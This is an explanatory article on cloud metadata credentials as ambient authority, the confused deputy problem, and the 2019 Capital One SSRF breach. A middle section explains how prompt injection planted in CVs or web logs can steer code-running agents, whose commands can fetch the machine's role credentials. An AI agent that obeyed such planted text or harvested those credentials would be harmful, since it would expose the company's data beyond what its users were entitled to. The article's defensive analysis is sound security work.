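# Cloud metadata credentials and default-mounted tokens as ambient authority for AI agents that run code

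## Machine identities, credentials and ambient authority

Programs on computers rented from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft routinely use the provider's other services to store files, query databases and send messages. Each service checks every request for proof that the sender is allowed to make it. Amazon's cloud has been able to supply that proof automatically since 2012, and Microsoft's since 2017. Code on a suitably configured machine asks for a credential and receives one. This arrangement assumes that the machine's owner chose the programs on it. AI agents that write and run their own code weaken that assumption, because an agent may respond to unchecked text by running code that no person has read.

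### One server and one bucket

A company might run a server that collects its web logs, condenses them every hour and writes the summaries to a bucket, a named store of files in the cloud. The server is a virtual machine, one of several simulated computers that share a physical one. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described such a machine as a virtual processor with its own memory area, data streams and isolated region of long-term storage. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out virtual machines through a service called EC2 and calls each one an instance. The company could instead run the log program in a container, which is lighter than a virtual machine. A program in a container has its own view of files and the network but shares the core of the operating system with other containers.

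The storage service must identify the writer before it accepts a summary. No person is at the server to log in, so the server acts under its own account, called a workload identity. On AWS, this identity is a role, a set of permissions that a machine or person takes on temporarily. Samuelsson, in *IAM roles for EC2 instances*, compares taking on a role to a hotel housekeeper acting as safety officer during the yearly fire drill, with permission to enter every room for that time.

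The owner attaches a permission policy to the role. This short document lists the actions the role allows and the resources it allows them on. The example policy in Kruse's *A Safer Way to Distribute AWS Credentials to EC2* is about as narrow as a policy can be. It permits only reading one configuration file, not listing the bucket or writing to it. A policy for the log server would likewise permit only writing to the summaries bucket.

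Such a policy follows the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words. Their two main reasons were that it limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They also recommended starting from no access and adding permissions, because people notice a mistaken refusal quickly but may miss a mistaken grant in normal use. Cloud roles are prone to this second error. If an engineer lets the log server read every bucket in the account, the hourly summaries still arrive and nothing looks wrong. AWS's current guide, *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, notes that developers sometimes grant more than an application requires when they first create a role, and points them to a tool that drafts a tighter policy from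 the role's recorded activity.

### Why the clouds hand out credentials

Before roles existed, the engineer would have created a long-term access key, in effect a user name and password for software, and copied it to the server. Kruse shows that the key usually ended up as two strings of characters pasted into the program's source code, where anyone who could read the code could read the key. A company whose number of servers grew and shrank automatically had to get the key safely onto each new machine and replace it everywhere at regular intervals. Kruse gives search patterns for finding forgotten keys and advises owners to consider deleting or replacing any they find, since they probably don't know where copies have gone.

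If the key is moved into a secure vault, the program still needs a credential to open the vault. Microsoft's *Keep credentials out of code* (2017) calls this "a classic bootstrap problem". The platform can solve this problem because it started the machine and can identify it.

On 11 June 2012, AWS (2012) announced that it would automatically make access keys available on any instance that a customer launched with a role. The instance gets the keys from the metadata service, a local web address where a cloud machine can look up facts about itself. The keys are temporary credentials, which last from a few minutes to several hours before AWS stops recognising them, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. On EC2, the platform replaces them several times a day without any action by the program. In Microsoft's version, the program also calls a local address for a token, while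 Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, places a token in a file inside the container.

This was an improvement for developers. "You only need to delete code", Kruse told them, and a stolen key that expires within hours is much less useful to a thief than one that works until somebody cancels it. But the change also let more programs use the key. Other software on the machine had to find a pasted key in the program that contained it, whereas a role is attached to the whole machine. AWS allows only one role per instance, so if the company installs a backup tool and a monitoring script beside the log program, all three can by default obtain the same credentials.

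Many of these credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use without proving that it also holds a cryptographic key. AWS's temporary credentials differ because they include a secret key that the program uses to sign each request but never sends. This gives little protection once someone has copied the whole set of credentials, because they can then sign requests too.

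### Authority that the program does not select

The term "ambient authority" comes from *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), which defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone who is allowed through. Its technical example is opening a file in Unix. A program gives the file's name but presents no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program is running under.

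Samuelsson's launch post for EC2 roles includes two versions of the same sample code. The older version sets out the access key, builds a session from it, and passes that session to the call that connects to a database. The newer version omits the key and session and makes the call with no arguments. The program's authority now comes from where it runs, rather than from credentials specified in the code.

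Amazon's software library still fetches a credential and signs the database request with it. The authority is ambient at the earlier step, when any program on the machine can get the credential from the local address. The cloud arrangement is looser than the Unix one in one respect, because a program that has fetched a cloud credential can send it elsewhere, whereas a Unix program can use its account's permissions only while it runs under that account.

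A capability, by contrast, names a particular resource and carries the right to use it, so a program cannot refer to the resource without also presenting its permission. Clouds offer something close to a capability in the presigned URL. AWS's *Uploading objects with presigned URLs* explains that such a URL lets a party with no AWS credentials upload a file to a bucket under a name the URL already specifies. If a trusted component gave the log program a new presigned URL every hour, the program could deliver its summaries without any role.

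Presigned URLs resemble capabilities but are easier to leak. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes them as bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. In most of the capability systems that Miller and colleagues discuss, the operating system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program cannot leak one merely by sending text.

Miller and colleagues also explain why ambient authority is so common. Most systems attach to each resource a list of the parties who may use it, which someone has to keep up to date. Running programs start and stop constantly, so administrators usually list user accounts, which change less often, and every program running under an account gets all of that account's permissions. In 2003 they knew of no list-based system that treated individual running programs as separate parties. A cloud role is coarse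 in the same way. The log server's policy can grant access to one bucket and not another, but it gives the log program and the script running next to it the same access.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story about what can go wrong under ambient authority even when no program is malicious. The story is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, which translates source code into runnable form, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory, SYSX. Tymshare's engineers wanted it to record statistics on language use in a file in that directory, so they gave it a licence to write to any file there.

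The same directory held BILL, the file of customers' billing information. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers had good reason to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but some customers had legitimate access to that directory, and the programmers had written the code before the directory had that name. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed and would need revision whenever someone added a new one. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong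 when someone else granted the licence. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had one authority from the customer who ran it and another from its licence, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats" between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the scheme did not extend easily to authority over things other than files. Hardy preferred capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would pass in another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to BILL would not have a capability for that file and so could not pass one in. A 2017 essay on the blog Habitat Chronicles quotes Hardy's summary of the lesson: "don't separate designation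 from authority".

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, puts the problem in set notation. Write (*o*, *r*) for the privilege of performing operation *o* on resource *r*, and Priv(*p*) for the set of privileges that party *p* holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

- (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege;
- (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it;
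- *U* sends *D* a request, and as a consequence *D* performs *o* on *r*.

In the Tymshare case, *U* was the customer, *D* was the compiler, *o* was writing and *r* was the billing file. The log server could be in the same position as the compiler if it let customers choose where their summaries go and its role covered buckets other than the customers' own.

The three conditions alone are too broad. A payment service that moves money between banks for customers who cannot access the banking system themselves would meet them, but it is not a confused deputy. Gallo therefore adds that the user must not have been entitled to cause the action, even indirectly. The compiler's routine writing of statistics falls outside the definition for a different reason, which is that the compiler does it on its own account and the customer does not choose the file.

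Gallo also proves that a system cannot guarantee against confused deputies if a program has its own authority in addition to what it receives from users, and the permission check looks only at what the caller holds, ignoring what caused the request. If the program's own authority covers (*o*, *r*) and a user's request leads it to attempt (*o*, *r*), the check finds a valid permission and allows the action. The log server's role policy, as sketched above, works this way because it checks whether the role may write to the bucket but not whose request led to the write.

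Removing ambient authority does not solve the problem by itself. Miller and colleagues point out that a program with separate, labelled keys can still go wrong if it tries every key until one works. They claim only that a program that cannot tell its authorities apart has no way to limit each one to its purpose.

### Agents that run code

A code-running agent is a language model in a loop that writes and executes code or shell commands to do a task. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes such systems in companies as reading context, forming plans, choosing and calling tools, and modifying business records. Suppose an engineer asks an agent on the log server to find out why yesterday's summaries are missing. Surrounding software sends the model the request and a description of the tools it may use. The model outputs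 a command, perhaps to list recent error messages. The software runs the command on the server and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer or the software stops it. Each command runs as an ordinary program on the machine, so unless someone has blocked access, it can obtain the role's credentials just as the log program can.

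In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. An attacker can do the same with web logs, because anyone who visits a website leaves text in its logs.

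David C argues that prompt injection stems from how language models work. Databases can keep commands separate from data, which let programmers bring earlier injection attacks under control. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them. David C therefore calls such models an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects that developers may only ever reduce the risk, not eliminate it. This is a forecast, and better training may help models distinguish commands from data. But David C's design advice, to limit what the system can do by means that do not depend on the model, holds even if injection becomes rare.

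An agent is a harder case than Hardy's compiler because it takes direction from everything it reads and can do whatever code can do on that machine. The compiler took only a file name from its user, and an engineer could at least list the places where it wrote a file. An agent may also hold more kinds of authority at once. Gallo mentions the agent's own service credentials, tokens that users have delegated to it, and separate permissions for individual tools. On the log server, if the role can read the company's other buckets, so can every command the agent runs, even though the engineer who asked about the missing summaries may have no right to read them.

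## How a metadata service gives credentials to any code on the machine

Under IMDSv1, the first version of Amazon's EC2 Instance Metadata Service, a program on the log server can get the role's credentials with two ordinary web requests. The requests contain no password or key and don't identify the program that sent them. The second version, IMDSv2, requires the program to get a session token first but returns the same credentials.

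### Two requests to a local address

Both requests go to 169.254.169.254, a link-local address. Routers do not forward traffic to link-local addresses, so every machine can use the same one and reach only its own metadata. Nicholson's *Cloud Instance Metadata Services (IMDS)* describes the data as a tree that a program can work down branch by branch. Many branches hold routine facts, such as the machine's region or the disk image it started from, and one holds the role's credentials.

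The program first requests the contents of that branch, and the response is the role's name. It then adds the name to the end of the address and sends a second request. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* prints a sample response, a short text record with seven fields. The program needs four of them:

- `AccessKeyId` identifies the key to AWS.
- `SecretAccessKey` is the secret with which the program signs its requests.
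- `Token` goes with every signed request, because AWS does not accept a temporary key without it.
- `Expiration` gives the time at which the credentials stop working.

The other three fields report that the request succeeded, when AWS last updated the credentials and what type they are.

AWS makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, so a program that requests them in time never loses access. Setting a maximum session length on the role does not shorten this cycle, because AWS exempts EC2 credentials from that setting. Expiry therefore limits how long a thief can use credentials copied once, but code that stays on the machine can keep requesting new ones.

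The platform also has to identify the machine that sent each request. According to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*, the request and response never leave the physical computer that runs the virtual machine. Software on that computer provides each virtual machine's network connection, so it can tell which one sent a request. The platform accepts that connection as proof of the machine's identity, so nobody has to install an initial secret on the machine.

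This proves which network connection sent the request, but not which program did. Microsoft gives the example of a virtual machine running inside another one. If a misconfiguration lets the inner machine use the outer machine's network card, the inner machine can contact the metadata service as the outer one. Access from containers also depends on the network. Azure lets owners of Kubernetes clusters block containers from the metadata service, but containers that share their host's network keep their access, according to Microsoft's *IMDS restriction*.

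### The header that Google and Azure require

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure use the same numeric address but reject the plain request that IMDSv1 accepts. The program must add a header, a labelled line sent with a web request but separate from the web address. The header is `Metadata-Flavor: Google` on Google Cloud, according to Google's *View and query VM metadata*, and `Metadata: true` on Azure, according to Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service*. Both companies publish these values, which are the same for every customer, so the header is not a password. Google describes it as a sign that the sender meant to ask for metadata.

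The header helps protect against server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request that the attacker has chosen. Many websites fetch an address that a visitor supplies, for example to show a preview of a page. A visitor who supplies the metadata address could receive the server's credentials. Tenable's *The default toxic combination of GCP Compute Engine instances* points out that on Google Cloud the attacker would also have to make the server add the header, which takes a more serious flaw in the website.

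Both clouds also refuse requests that contain an `X-Forwarded-For` header. Proxies, which pass along requests for others, commonly add this header to record the original sender, so the check often blocks an outsider's request that a proxy relays to the metadata address by mistake. Google's early metadata addresses did not enforce the header that requests must now include, and Google shut them down in 2020, according to GitGuardian's *Legacy metadata endpoints should not be explicitly enabled*.

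None of this restricts code already on the machine, since any program can add a header to its own request. Microsoft calls the service "unauthenticated and open to all processes on the VM". Google tells customers to sandbox any process that should not reach the metadata server.

Google also offers an encrypted version of the service on some machines, which requires programs to present a certificate. Google deliberately stores this certificate where every process on the machine can read it, so that programs have the same access as over the unencrypted address. The encryption protects against someone who impersonates the metadata server or tampers with its responses.

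Google Cloud and Azure also return a different kind of credential from Amazon's, an access token. Google's sample response contains the token, its remaining life of 3,599 seconds and its type, "Bearer". On Azure, the program's request names the service for which it wants a token, such as storage. According to *How Managed Identities Work Vm* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, Azure then uses a client ID and a certificate that it configured earlier to call Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service, which returns a signed access token.

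A program on Google Cloud can limit the damage from a leaked token by asking for a weaker one, such as one that can only read from storage. But a program that does not ask gets a token with every scope the machine has, so the option does not restrict careless or hostile code.

### Containers and functions

A company that runs the log program in a container may not want it to use the whole machine's role. Amazon's container service can give each task (a container or a small group of them) its own role. A program in the task receives a path in an environment variable, which is a named value passed to it at startup. It requests that path from a second local address to get the task's credentials. The task's role has narrower authority than the machine's, but all the code in the task still shares it.

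Serverless functions are small programs that a cloud runs on demand, on machines the customer does not manage. AWS Lambda, Amazon's serverless function service, gives each function an execution role, the workload identity whose permissions the function's code can use. Lambda puts the role's temporary credentials in environment variables, so the code does not have to request them.

A program passes its environment variables to the programs it starts unless it removes them. A programmer can therefore keep credentials stored in those variables from a helper program by leaving them out. If the credentials come from a metadata address, the programmer would have to restrict the helper's network access instead. By default, the helper can get the credentials in both cases.

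### How an ordinary command finds the credentials

Few programmers write these requests themselves. Suppose an engineer on the log server copies yesterday's summaries to the bucket with a one-line command that names the file and the bucket but includes no access key. The command works because Amazon's command-line tool checks a fixed list of places for credentials, called the default credential chain, and finds the role's credentials at the metadata address. AWS's *Use credentials for Amazon EC2 instance metadata* confirms that the tool does this automatically when the instance has a role.

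Amazon's software libraries do the same. AWS gives the order for an older version of its Java library:

1. environment variables;
2. Java system properties, which are settings for the running Java program;
3. a web identity token, which the library exchanges for a role's credentials;
4. a credentials file in the user's home directory;
5. the container credential address, if the environment variable for it exists;
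6. the EC2 metadata service.

AWS (2025) describes all of its libraries as checking a series of places for credentials in order, though the details differ between languages. The PHP library stops at the first valid credentials. Like the newer version of Samuelsson's sample, the sample code for the current Java library in AWS's *Credentials chain* specifies no credentials, so it uses the default chain.

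Google Cloud's *Application default credentials* lists three steps for finding credentials: checking an environment variable that points to a credentials file, then a file that a developer creates by logging in with Google's command-line tool, then the account attached to the machine. *Google Cloud Application default credentials vs your personal gcloud credentials* (2020) adds that the last step also covers Kubernetes Engine, Cloud Run and App Engine, Google's services for running containers and applications.

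The chain is meant to let the same code run unchanged on a developer's laptop and on a server. As a result, the code may use the developer's own login on the laptop, but it uses the machine's account on the server. The chain checks for a key file before it checks for the role's credentials. If an engineer once left a personal key in an account's home directory on the log server, a command run from that account could therefore use the engineer's permissions instead of the role's, and nothing in the command would show it.

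Programmers can override the chain by specifying credentials in code. An environment variable can also stop Amazon's command-line tool and software libraries, such as those for Python and Java, from using the metadata service. But the service still responds to any program that sends the two requests without checking the variable.

### What a new machine receives

A metadata service can hand out a role's credentials only if the machine has a role. On AWS, the owner has to specify one, either at launch or later. On Azure, the owner has to enable a managed identity, Microsoft's name for a workload identity whose credentials the platform manages, and then grant it permissions. On both clouds, someone has to decide to give the machine access, though they may still grant too much.

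Google Cloud has a different default. Its form of workload identity is called a service account. When a customer turns on Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service, in a project (a named group of cloud resources), Google creates a default service account in that project. Google Cloud's *Service accounts* states that every virtual machine created through Google's web console or command-line tool receives this account unless the person creating it picks another account or none.

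Two settings determine what the account can do from a given machine. The first is the account's roles. Google has traditionally given it the Editor role on the whole project, which lets it create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services. The second is the machine's access scopes, an older mechanism that limits which services the machine's tokens work for. The default scopes allow a program to read from storage and to write logs and performance data, among a few other things. Both settings must allow an action, so a new machine with the default account and scopes cannot use most of the Editor role's permissions.

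In *Exploring Google Cloud Default Service Accounts*, Tafani-Dereeper (2024), a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog, found that such a machine can still list and read every storage bucket in the project. It can also download all of the project's container images, the packaged files from which containers start, and these often contain secrets. If the log server ran on Google Cloud with these defaults, it could read the company's payroll bucket even though its only job is to write summaries.

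The scopes are also a weak barrier. Google says they do not apply to calls made with gRPC, a common way for programs to call services. It advises customers to set the broadest scope on every machine and control access through roles alone. This works well for an account with narrow roles, but an owner who broadens the scope and leaves the default account with its Editor role gives every program on the machine control over most of the project.

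Tafani-Dereeper measured how common this was in September and October 2024, using thousands of virtual machines belonging to Datadog's customers. More than one in three used the default account. Of all the machines, 20% had the default scopes and 13% had an unrestricted scope, which the article equates with being an administrator of the project. The 13% figure may overstate the danger because it counts scopes, not roles, and in 31% of projects the default account had no privileged role. Datadog's customers may also not be typical of Google's.

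By then Google had already changed the default for new customers. In March 2024, De Burgh and Kapoor (2024) announced in *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* that default service accounts in new organisations would no longer receive the Editor role, which they called "overly-permissive". An organisation is the top-level resource that holds a company's projects. Google Cloud applies the rule to all organisations created on or after 3 May 2024, and to some created in the preceding months. New machines in these organisations still come with the default account, but it can do nothing until someone grants it a role.

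The change did not apply to existing organisations. Their administrators have to turn the rule on themselves, and because it affects only accounts created afterwards, they also have to remove the Editor role from older accounts. Administrators of new organisations can turn the rule off.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Build service account updates* explains that in May and June 2024 the company also made the default account the standard choice for new projects in Cloud Build, a service that compiles and packages software. Google presents this as a security improvement over the separate account that Cloud Build used before. But if an administrator grants the default account a role so that a build can finish, every virtual machine that uses the account gets the same permission.

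### Whether the authority is ambient

Miller and colleagues define authority as ambient when its user exercises it without selecting it. Fetching a credential from IMDSv1 fits this definition well. The program names a role in its second request, but it is only repeating the name that the service returned to its first, and the service would return the same name to any other program on the machine.

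Azure gives a program more choice. The program names the service it wants a token for, and on a machine with several identities it can specify one by its client ID. It presents no proof that it is entitled to that identity. It can therefore name an authority it has not been given, and Hardy blamed this separation of naming from authority for the overwritten billing file.

The program presents a credential with the storage request that follows, so the request does not use ambient authority in the strict sense. But the default credential chain picks that credential without instruction from the programmer, which removes most of the difference in practice.

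A metadata service gives a role's credentials to programs running under any user account on the machine. Suppose the log program and the backup tool run under different accounts on the server. If the log program kept a key in a private file, the operating system would stop the backup tool from reading it. If the log program uses a role instead, the backup tool can request the same credentials from the metadata address, because the service does not check which account made the request.

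The owner can restore part of this boundary. Nicholson describes firewall rules on a Linux server that let only root, the administrator account, contact the metadata address. The rules fail if an attacker takes over an allowed account or gains enough control to remove them.

In November 2025, Microsoft announced the general availability of a stronger check, the Metadata Security Protocol (Shaik, 2025, *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)*). A small security program inside the virtual machine intercepts each metadata request and identifies the process and user behind it. If the owner's list permits the request, the security program signs it cryptographically with a secret it shares with the metadata service. The service refuses unsigned requests, so code that bypasses the security program doesn't receive credentials, whereas code that bypasses ordinary firewall rules does.

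According to Microsoft's documentation, when an owner enables the protocol, only requests that bypass the agent fail from the start. The agent continues to approve metadata requests from all users until the owner writes a narrower list. Shaik makes a stronger claim, describing access under the protocol as "locked down by default".

A narrower list of approved programs makes the authority less widely available, but it remains ambient. An approved program still presents no credential of its own. Access now depends on which process makes the request instead of which machine, so all the code in an approved process has access. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that the median cloud application it examined included 129 third-party software packages. It also describes Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through such packages and looks for credentials in the metadata service.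 If an approved log program included a malicious package, the package's requests would be treated as coming from the log program.

An EC2 instance with no role attached still has some AWS credentials. A request for an attached role's credentials returns nothing, but every instance also has what AWS calls an instance identity role, and any program on the machine can fetch that role's credentials from another path in the metadata service. The role allows only a few actions, such as registering the machine's login keys, sending security reports to Amazon and asking AWS which identity the program is using. The owner cannot restrict the role's permissions, because the customer's permission policies do not apply to it.

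The instance identity role can also lead to a broader role through AWS Systems Manager, a service for administering machines. If the owner has turned on a setting called Default Host Management Configuration, Systems Manager uses the instance identity role to recognise the instance and can then pass it the broader role. An engineer who launched the machine without a role may not know about this. An administrator can also attach an ordinary role to a running instance, and every program on it then gains that role's permissions without any change to its code.

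Metadata can also contain other secrets. Nicholson notes that the start-up data an owner passes to a machine may include passwords, and Google warns that any process able to query the metadata server can read private keys stored there. A machine without a role can therefore still expose secrets to any program on it.

Once a program has fetched the credential, a copy also works elsewhere, so using it no longer depends on running on the machine. AWS's instructions describe using an instance's credentials from another computer, for example to test a policy.

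Owners can limit the use of stolen credentials with a data perimeter, which makes a cloud service accept a valid credential only if the request also comes from a trusted account or network. Datadog found such rules at 55% of the organisations it studied on AWS in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Most of the rules applied to individual storage buckets, and only 2.3% of organisations used the main kind of policy that covers many accounts at once. A stolen credential could therefore still work from outside on resources the rules did not cover.

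## The Capital One breach and the forged request

In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer in Seattle, used the role of a Capital One server to copy credit card applications out of the bank's storage buckets. The breach exposed data on about 106 million people. Thompson had no password or key for the bank's systems, but she got the role's credentials through a misconfigured firewall, most probably by server-side request forgery (SSRF), which turns a server into a confused deputy.

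### How the forgery works

An SSRF attack needs a server that sends requests to addresses outsiders supply. Suppose the company adds a page to its log server so that customers can check whether their websites are running. The server requests whatever address a customer types and shows the response. With IMDSv1, a visitor can use the page to make the server send the two metadata requests, and the page will display the role's credentials. The same requests sent from the visitor's own browser would not reach the server's metadata.

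This meets Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy. The visitor (*U*) lacks the privilege of reading (*o*) the server's credentials (*r*), but the server (*D*) has it and reads them because of the visitor's request. The visitor was never entitled to cause this, even indirectly. As in Hardy's story, the outsider supplies a name and the program acts on it with its own authority, which here is only the server's position on the network. The obvious fix, blocking the metadata address, leaves the company's other internal addresses open, much as a special rule for BILL would have left Tymshare's other files exposed.

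This mistake is easy to make with a web application firewall, which sits between a website and the public, inspects incoming requests and forwards the ones it accepts. Because it forwards requests from strangers, a wrong setting can let them choose where the requests go.

### March to July 2019

The most detailed early account is the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, which FBI agent Joel Martini swore to on 29 July 2019. Martini relied heavily on Capital One's logs and analysis. He wrote that a firewall misconfiguration let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers, which executed them.

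A file on GitHub contained that server's address, three commands and a list of more than 700 of the bank's folders or buckets. Capital One determined that the first command obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF usually stands for web application firewall). The second command used the role to list the buckets, and the third copied data from those the role could read.

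According to the bank's logs, someone tried to reach Capital One's data on 12 March from an address belonging to a company that hides its customers' locations. On 22 March, someone working through the anonymity network Tor used the role to list the buckets several times and copied files of credit card applications. Someone listed the buckets again on 21 April, the date on the GitHub file.

The March credentials would have expired by then, so the April listing must have needed a new set. Securosis, a security research firm, noted in its reconstruction of the attack that someone with persistent access can renew the credentials. The first command still worked when Capital One tested it after learning of the breach.

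In June, Thompson sent Twitter messages about the theft to a cybersecurity professional and threatened to distribute the data. Capital One learned of the breach on 17 July, when an outsider emailed its address for reporting security flaws to say that some of its data appeared to be on GitHub. The bank confirmed the intrusion two days later and contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Paige Thompson* (2022). The GitHub address included Thompson's full name, and agents searched her home on 29 July.

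About 100 million of the people affected were in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to ORX News. Most of the stolen data came from people and small businesses that had applied for cards between 2005 and 2019, according to *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, a customer lawsuit that drew on the bank's July 2019 filing. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth, incomes and credit scores. Martini counted about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers, while Capital One's public statement put the figures at 140,000 and 80,000, as reported in NWPB's *Seattle Woman Charged In Capital One Data Breach*. The bank also said that no card account numbers or login credentials were compromised, according to GeekWire.

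Even the higher figure is only about one Social Security number per 700 Americans affected, probably because Capital One had encrypted some sensitive fields or replaced them with stand-in values (tokenisation). Martini gave Social Security numbers as an example of data the bank had protected this way. It had not done so for names, addresses, dates of birth or credit histories.

In *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), a ruling on an appeal over Thompson's sentence, the Ninth Circuit recounts that she used a script to scan millions of AWS addresses for vulnerable systems. She obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30, including Capital One.

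### What the record establishes about the forged request

Martini's complaint does not mention SSRF or the metadata service. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), filed two years later, describes the method in similarly general terms. It alleges that misconfigured firewalls let outside commands reach customers' servers, and that Thompson used such commands to obtain credentials for particular roles, then used those roles to list and copy data. It does not explain how the commands got the credentials from a server.

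The credentials probably came from the metadata service, where a program on an EC2 machine normally gets its role's credentials. Thompson could have reached it in two ways. The firewall might have relayed her web requests to the metadata address, which would be SSRF. Or a flaw might have let her run her own programs on the server, and those programs could have made the requests. Martini's statement that the server "executed" her commands fits the second explanation better if taken literally, but he may have used the word loosely.

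The best public evidence for SSRF comes from Amazon. Some press reports had already speculated about it when Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in August 2019. AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, replied on 13 August that "we believe a SSRF attack was used", according to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. An Amazon spokesperson later referred without qualification to "the SSRF technique used in this incident", according to The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*. Amazon ran the metadata service and had a commercial reason to play down any weakness in it, which makes these statements more credible. However, they are the company's conclusion about its customer's server, and the charges do not include the technical evidence behind them.

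Requiring a header on metadata requests, as Google and Microsoft already did, would probably have prevented the breach if the firewall only relayed plain requests, but it would not have stopped an intruder who could run programs on the server.

### Removing one link at a time

A correctly configured firewall would have kept Thompson's commands from reaching the server, and her script would have moved on to the next address. But the role would still have had all its permissions, and any later flaw in software on the same machine could have exposed them.

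If the firewall had stayed misconfigured but the server had no role, the metadata service would have had no credentials for the bank's buckets. But the firewall presumably needed some access to AWS, so the bank would have had to supply it another way, perhaps with a key in a private file. A forged web request to the metadata address could not have read that file, though an intruder running programs on the server might have.

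Removing the role's permission to read the buckets that held the credit card applications would have protected the applications from any flaw on that server, however Thompson obtained the credentials. A firewall has no obvious reason to read credit card applications, and the complaint contains evidence that this one did not normally do so. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not ordinarily list buckets. Nearly seven months of logs show the role accessing one of the stolen files only once, on 22 March, when Thompson copied it. Removing only the role's permission to list buckets would have helped less, because she could still have read any bucket whose name she found elsewhere.

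Thompson had credentials from at least 200 organisations but is known to have stolen data from far fewer. The Ninth Circuit notes that she copied data "if the credentials permitted". Narrow roles may explain part of the gap, but so may empty buckets or a lack of time or interest. Some organisations' credentials also let her create virtual servers in their accounts, which she used to mine cryptocurrency at their expense.

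An alarm could have detected the intrusion on 22 March, when a role that did not normally list buckets did so repeatedly from a network that people use to hide their identity. But Thompson copied files to her computer the same day, so the bank would have had to respond within hours to stop her. A prompt response could also have closed the hole before the April listing and avoided most of the 117-day delay between the copying and the email. It would probably not have led the FBI to Thompson so quickly, because she had disguised her location and investigators identified her largely from what she later posted online.

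### Whose fault it was

Amazon held Capital One responsible. Schmidt told Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He said the bank had misconfigured its firewall and made matters worse by setting permissions "likely broader than intended". Capital One controlled both settings, and the role's broad permissions made much of the damage possible.

The spokesperson went further, saying that the forgery was one of many steps Thompson took after gaining access and that she could have used other methods instead. This is harder to reconcile with the complaint, which describes obtaining the credentials as the first of the three commands. Until then, Thompson had none of the role's permissions. She would have had other methods if she could already run programs on the server, but Amazon's statements here don't show that she could.

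Wyden argued in his August letter that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask whether the technology needs to be safer and whether its maker shares responsibility, according to Compliance Alliance's *More US Lawmakers Questioning Capital One, Amazon*. Schmidt conceded there might have been "small numbers" of other cases that customers had not reported to Amazon, as Banking Dive noted. He also said AWS would start scanning for misconfigured firewalls and warning the customers who owned them.

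Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate Amazon. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, an announcement from Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" about the weakness and had kept selling a defective service. According to CIO Dive, their letter cited a prominent public demonstration of such attacks in 2014 and an August 2018 warning to AWS from a researcher who recommended precautions like those at Google and Microsoft. Amazon called the senators' claim "baseless" in a statement that Threatpost reprinted. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment on a possible investigation.

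Evidence from Thompson's trial and appeal strengthens Wyden's argument. If one person with a scanning script could collect credentials from at least 200 organisations, the weakness was not unique to Capital One, and Schmidt's "small numbers" seems too low. Customers had made the mistakes, but Amazon was the only company that could make them less harmful for all customers. It added a session token to the exchange in IMDSv2.

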